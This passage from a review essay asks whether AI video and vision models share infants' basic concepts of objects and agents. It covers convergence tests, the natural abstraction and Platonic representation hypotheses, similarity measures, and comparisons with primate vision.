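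There is even less evidence on whether models understand helping. Treger and Ullman mention a 2025 study by Schiatti and colleagues that found similarities in how people and models process videos of helping and hindering. These similarities do not establish that the models understand what the helped agent was trying to do.

### Stories about other minds

Many tests of "theory of mind" in language models use written stories, such as the one in which Anne moves Sally's marble. These tests usually assess reasoning about beliefs, whereas BIB covers only goals and how agents pursue them. In the written tests, the model is also told that Sally is a person, what she did, and that she was away when the marble moved. In BIB, the observer has to work out from moving shapes that there is an agent and what it wants.

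A language model's training data may also contain many versions of the same story. Li and colleagues note that language models that had early success on such tasks failed after small changes to the wording or situation. That evidence dates from 2023, so it doesn't show how current models perform. Even success on every variation would show only that a model can reason about agents once someone has described them.

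GPT-4o did slightly better than people on CoreCognition's questions about intentions, but in Treger and Ullman's test it chose the old place about as often for a girl or a dog as for a ball.

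## Do different learners arrive at the same basic concepts?

Five-month-olds and video models can both respond differently to possible and impossible events, but this doesn't show that they share a concept. Wang (2026), in *Visual Categorization*, gives the example of a learner that sees a flamingo in one group and a tuna in another. The learner could be sorting by "bird versus fish" or "flies versus swims", and only a new case, such as a penguin, shows which rule it has adopted. An image classifier can match people on ordinary photographs and still label a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, because it relies on texture while people rely on shape.

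### Five tests of convergence

Learners converge on a concept if, despite differences in design and experience, they group the same cases together, including unfamiliar ones, and use that grouping to predict what will happen. For objects and agents, this suggests five tests:

1. Do the learners draw the same distinctions, such as between a person and the chair under them?
2. Do they make the same errors? A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so a shared mistake is better evidence of a shared concept than a shared success.
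3. Do the concepts appear in the same order during learning?
4. Does the result hold across architectures and training data? If only one design finds objects, the design may be the reason.
5. Does the model use the concept when it predicts, or can researchers only read it from the model's internal states?

A model could fail the tests of errors and order and still reach the same concepts by a different route. Failing any of the other three tests would be more direct evidence against convergence.

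### Two hypotheses

The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect convergence. *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) begins with the idea that most details of a physical system don't matter far away from it. A ball contains an enormous number of atoms, but its position, speed and size are nearly enough to predict when it will reach the other side of a room. According to the hypothesis, most systems can be summarised this briefly, and a wide variety of learners will find roughly the same summaries, which are also the concepts people use. "Object" would be a natural summary for any learner that has to predict what happens in a room. "Agent" might be another, since one goal can summarise many movements.

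*Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of this work, separates the hypothesis from Wentworth's mathematical account of what makes an abstraction natural, so the hypothesis could be right even if the mathematics is wrong. A more serious difficulty is that the usefulness of a summary depends on what the learner has to predict. A model that only fills in missing parts of three-second clips gains little from representing things that stay hidden for a minute.

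Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on one statistical model of reality. Their claim is about whole representations rather than particular concepts. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On this view, images and text are like the shadows, and a good enough learner should recover the reality that produced them.

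"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" argues that models converge partly because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so broader training leaves models less room to differ. It also notes that learners with different senses may never converge completely. Touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour. If learning about solidity requires touch, learners without it could form a different concept of solidity.

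### Measuring similarity

Two models' internal states are lists of numbers with no shared meaning, so researchers can't compare them directly. They can compare which items each model treats as alike. Huh and colleagues find the k items closest to each item in both models and calculate the share that the two lists have in common:

similarity = average over all items of (neighbours in common ÷ k)

In this invented example, three models process four video clips, and k is 1. The table gives each clip's nearest neighbour.

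| Clip | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball on grass | Ball on tiles | Dog on grass | Dog on grass |
| Dog on grass | Dog on tiles | Ball on grass | Ball on grass |
| Ball on tiles | Ball on grass | Dog on tiles | Ball on grass |
| Dog on tiles | Dog on grass | Ball on tiles | Ball on tiles |

Models B and C agree on three of the four clips, so their similarity is 75%. A and C score 25%, and A and B score zero. Unrelated models would score 33% on average, because each clip has only three possible neighbours. In general, the chance level is (number of neighbours compared) ÷ (number of items − 1), which is about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

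Other measures are global. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), for instance, compares the similarity of every pair of items in one model with that of the same pair in the other. Two models can give items the same nearest neighbours but differ in the overall pattern of similarities.

### Evidence for and against growing similarity

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another. They also gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more often the captions it represented as similar belonged to pictures that the vision models also represented as similar.

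Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some of this trend can arise by chance. Larger models often describe each item with more numbers, which raises CKA even for unrelated models. They also have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which tends to rise by chance as the number of comparisons grows.

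To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle which caption belongs to which picture and repeat the whole calculation many times. They set a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and count only what lies above it:

corrected score = (observed score − threshold) ÷ (1 − threshold)

If the threshold is 0.30, an observed score of 0.44 becomes 0.20. Anything below the threshold counts as zero.

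The correlation between language models' ability and their CKA with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Larger video models also shared more neighbours with better language models, but their CKA scores showed no such trend. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which things are neighbours, but not on how far apart things are.

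Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the correction for choosing the best layers can itself remove the trend in global similarity, so global convergence is still an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but adds that researchers don't agree on what the representations are converging to, which is the question that matters for studying concepts of objects and agents.

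*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) has the most relevant result for video. It compared V-JEPA 2, which learned without labels, with models trained to name actions in clips where the order of the frames matters. For each action, the researchers found the direction of change in a model's internal state that would raise its score for that action. They used 139 actions to find a single rotation that aligned these directions between two models. The rotation let them steer V-JEPA 2 with another model's directions for 35 left-out actions, and steer other models with V-JEPA 2's.

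This is better evidence than a similarity score, because the shared structure affected what the models did. But V-JEPA 2 can't name actions by itself, so the researchers read its states through a classifier that Meta had trained on human labels. The result shows that V-JEPA 2's states can support the same action categories, but not that it would have divided the videos that way without the labels.

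### Similar representations without objects

Models B and C in the example are fairly similar, but both mostly group the clips by the floor, which doesn't require representing the ball or the dog. Real models could likewise agree about which clips are alike because they respond to the same settings, colours or types of movement.

A concept of an object also needs structure that these measures don't test. The model has to represent which parts belong together, keep two similar balls distinct, and connect a ball that goes behind a screen with the one that comes out. A model that uses a single description for a whole clip can place it near other ball clips without doing any of this. Similarly, with agents, a model may place clips of people reaching for cups near each other because they all contain hands and cups, even if it doesn't represent anyone's goal.

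Low similarity doesn't rule out shared concepts either. A model that encodes each object separately may arrange clips quite differently from one that encodes the whole scene as a single code, yet both may predict where a hidden ball will emerge. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that researchers should judge representations by how they work within the whole system. For objects and agents, this means testing how a model uses its representations of them.

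### Distinctions

The best evidence that very different learners draw the same distinction concerns animate and inanimate things. Wang describes an experiment from Gouki Okazawa's laboratory in which three monkeys learned more than ten ways of sorting pictures over about 315,000 trials. They learned common categories in two or three days and applied them to new pictures, including kinds of objects not seen in training.

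The monkeys could sort animate from inanimate things and large objects from small ones, but did not learn a general rule for separating Eastern from Western cultural objects, which people do easily. When the researchers divided pictures into arbitrary groups, the monkeys learned slowly and did poorly on new examples. The monkeys behaved most like networks trained only on images, while people behaved more like networks trained on images with text. Monkeys and image networks therefore seem to learn some of the same distinctions easily without language.

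But the monkeys sorted still pictures, which they could do by appearance alone. As Wang points out, the monkeys may not understand what it means to be alive. An infant who treats a plain box as an agent because it moves by itself is making a different distinction, based on motion that a still picture can't show.

The agreement is weaker for objects, where the relevant distinction is between possible and impossible events. Hristov and colleagues trained linear probes on V-JEPA 2's internal states for IntPhys 2 videos. The probes identified which of four appearances a clip had with about 98% accuracy, but whether its event was possible with only about 58% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers warn against treating these figures as amounts of information on a common scale. Still, a linear probe could barely detect the distinction that infant experiments are designed to test.

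Internò and colleagues found a closer match between the networks and adult brains in videos where two objects go behind a screen and either both or only one comes out. After the objects reappeared, the networks' signal and the brain signal were both higher for the possible videos, in which both objects came out. The signals may therefore have reflected the number of visible objects rather than whether the event was possible.

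### Errors

*Moving Forward with Video Saliency* (2026) compared where people look in videos with where models predict they will look. When something briefly hid an iron rod in a workshop, people kept looking at where the rod was, while the models' predictions shifted to whatever was visible. In a badminton clip, the predictions centered on the players and missed the shuttle. These are individual examples involving adults, but they show a difference between people and models in the situation that object permanence covers.

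Video generators make other mistakes. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, three balls passed behind a screen and Gemini Omni Flash produced four, an error infants are not known to make. In another, Seedance 2.5 made three hidden objects appear suddenly from an empty area.

A better test would use the incorrect rules that infants follow at particular ages, such as the one that makes them look longer at a box balanced on its middle third. If a video model also had a larger error for that event than for a matched ordinary one, it might share the infants' rule. Most benchmarks can't detect this because they count any surprise at a possible event as a failure.

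### The order of development

The infant experiments don't establish a clear sequence among permanence, continuity and solidity, partly because a single test often depends on two of them. They do show that infants respond to all three before they finish learning about support. The original V-JEPA did well on support but not on solidity, so it does not seem to follow the infants' order.

A finished model's scores don't show the order in which it learned the concepts. A concept may have a low score because its test is harder, and the model may have learned the high-scoring concepts at any point in training. To compare development, researchers would have to save copies of a model during training and test each copy with videos that are equally difficult across concepts. They would also need to show the same videos to infants of several ages.

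The human scores in IntPhys come from adults, so they can't be used to compare AI systems with infants. The Baby Intuitions Benchmark has infant data, but only from infants about eleven months old.

Xu and Cai suggest studying how expectations emerge by using models trained on different amounts of head-camera video. Their own small model performed too close to chance to show the order in which expectations emerge, and the order that Aw and colleagues measured may only reflect how hard each test was. There is not yet good evidence on whether models and infants develop in the same order.

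### Architectures, data and use

Models trained on the same data can acquire different concepts. Two networks trained for the Baby Intuitions Benchmark made opposite predictions about where an agent would go, and V-JEPA 2 models of different sizes tracked a hidden ball for different lengths of time.

When models do agree, the training data may be the reason. People filmed nearly all the video these models learn from, and they usually point cameras at people and things. A model might learn to represent whatever is in the middle of the frame, and its agreement with other models would then reflect how people film as much as how the world is. Footage from fixed cameras that nobody aimed at anything in particular would be a useful comparison.

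Current models do worst on objects in the test of use. Xie and Alanwar found, for example, that V-JEPA 2's predictions left out hidden balls. Models trained to predict the effects of actions would be a better place to look for a concept in use, because a robot that plans a movement has to take hidden objects into account. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have barely studied convergence in such models.

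### Primate vision

Researchers also compare artificial networks with primate brains. Most of these studies record from the inferior temporal cortex, a region that helps primates recognise objects, and measure how well a network's internal states predict the neurons' responses.

Dunnhofer, Micheloni and Kar (2026), in *Better, But Not Sufficient*, recorded from 131 sites in this region while two monkeys watched very short videos. They trained a decoder to read the direction of an object's motion from the responses, then tested it on videos in which random dots of colour moved along the same paths. The decoder still worked, so the neurons represented the motion even without the object's normal appearance. Decoders trained on the responses of video networks fell to chance on the dot videos.

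Later that year, *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI* (Kar, 2026) tested a wider range of models, including ones that learn by predicting video. Most networks trained to recognise what is in a video again did poorly when appearance changed but motion stayed the same. The predictive models handled the change well and came closest to the monkeys' neural responses. But no model reproduced how those responses shifted over time, from depending mainly on appearance to representing motion regardless of appearance.

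This result is relevant to object concepts because infants also use motion, for example to see the two ends of a partly hidden rod as one object. A learner that can separate motion from appearance has one of the abilities it needs to do this. However, the study did not test whether the models or the monkeys represented hidden objects or goals, and it compared the models with monkeys and people, not infants.

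Two other papers also link prediction to a closer match with the brain. *Modeling shape-from-motion processing in the primate dorsoventral visual pathways* found that models trained to predict missing features of videos best matched neural responses and human behaviour. *Future Video Generation Better Aligns with the Human Visual Cortex* (2026) found that a model's internal states matched the human visual cortex better when the model generated the future of a video than when it reconstructed the part already shown.

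There are also strong reasons to doubt that models and brains are converging overall. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, notes that networks explain only about half the variation in the responses of high-level visual neurons, much as they did ten years ago. Beyond a certain level of accuracy, better image classifiers explain less of this variation. A model can also match the recordings for the wrong reasons. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that leading models seemed equally good at predicting brain activity, but differed when researchers used them to design images to control how neurons fired.

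Mineault suggests that brains and networks can share a small set of features even if each model also has many of its own. This would fit the idea of core concepts rather well, but nobody has shown that the shared features correspond to objects or agents.

### Tests that assume the answer

People wrote all these benchmarks in terms of objects and agents. A probe for "ball present" can show whether a model represents a ball, but it can't show that the model divides the scene in some other way. Suppose a model distinguished things that hands move from everything else. It would pass many tests of objects, because hands move many objects in ordinary video. Researchers might then describe it as having a partial concept of an object, when it actually had a complete concept of things that hands move.

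The tests still have some value because models often fail them, but the objection limits what a success shows. To find out whether a model divides the world into objects by default, researchers would have to compare objects with rival categories, such as the arbitrary groups in the monkey experiment. If a model learned to sort scenes by objects much faster than by equally simple alternatives, such as regions of similar texture or things moved by hands, that would be evidence that it already divided scenes into objects.

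A more ambitious solution would be to find a model's categories without naming them beforehand. Wentworth's long-term aim is an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would identify the abstractions in an environment and express them in a standard form. Researchers could then check whether objects and agents were among them. Existing methods are much more limited, and even the procedure Aw and colleagues used to outline objects had a built-in rule for what counts as one object.

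### What would count against convergence

A weak model's failure is poor evidence against either hypothesis, because both allow a poor learner to miss what a better one would find. Defenders could therefore dismiss every failure by saying the model was not yet good enough. To prevent this, researchers should decide in advance what counts as good enough, such as predicting realistic video as well as people do when objects stay hidden for several seconds.

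There would be strong evidence against convergence if several models reached that standard but divided scenes differently, and their predictions depended on those divisions. It would also count against convergence if models agreed less about which parts of a scene form one object, or what an agent is trying to reach, as they got better at prediction. Image classifiers already show a similar pattern with the brain, since the most accurate ones match its neurons less well. But they learned to label photographs, which doesn't require predicting what happens next, so the more important test is whether the same thing happens in models that predict.
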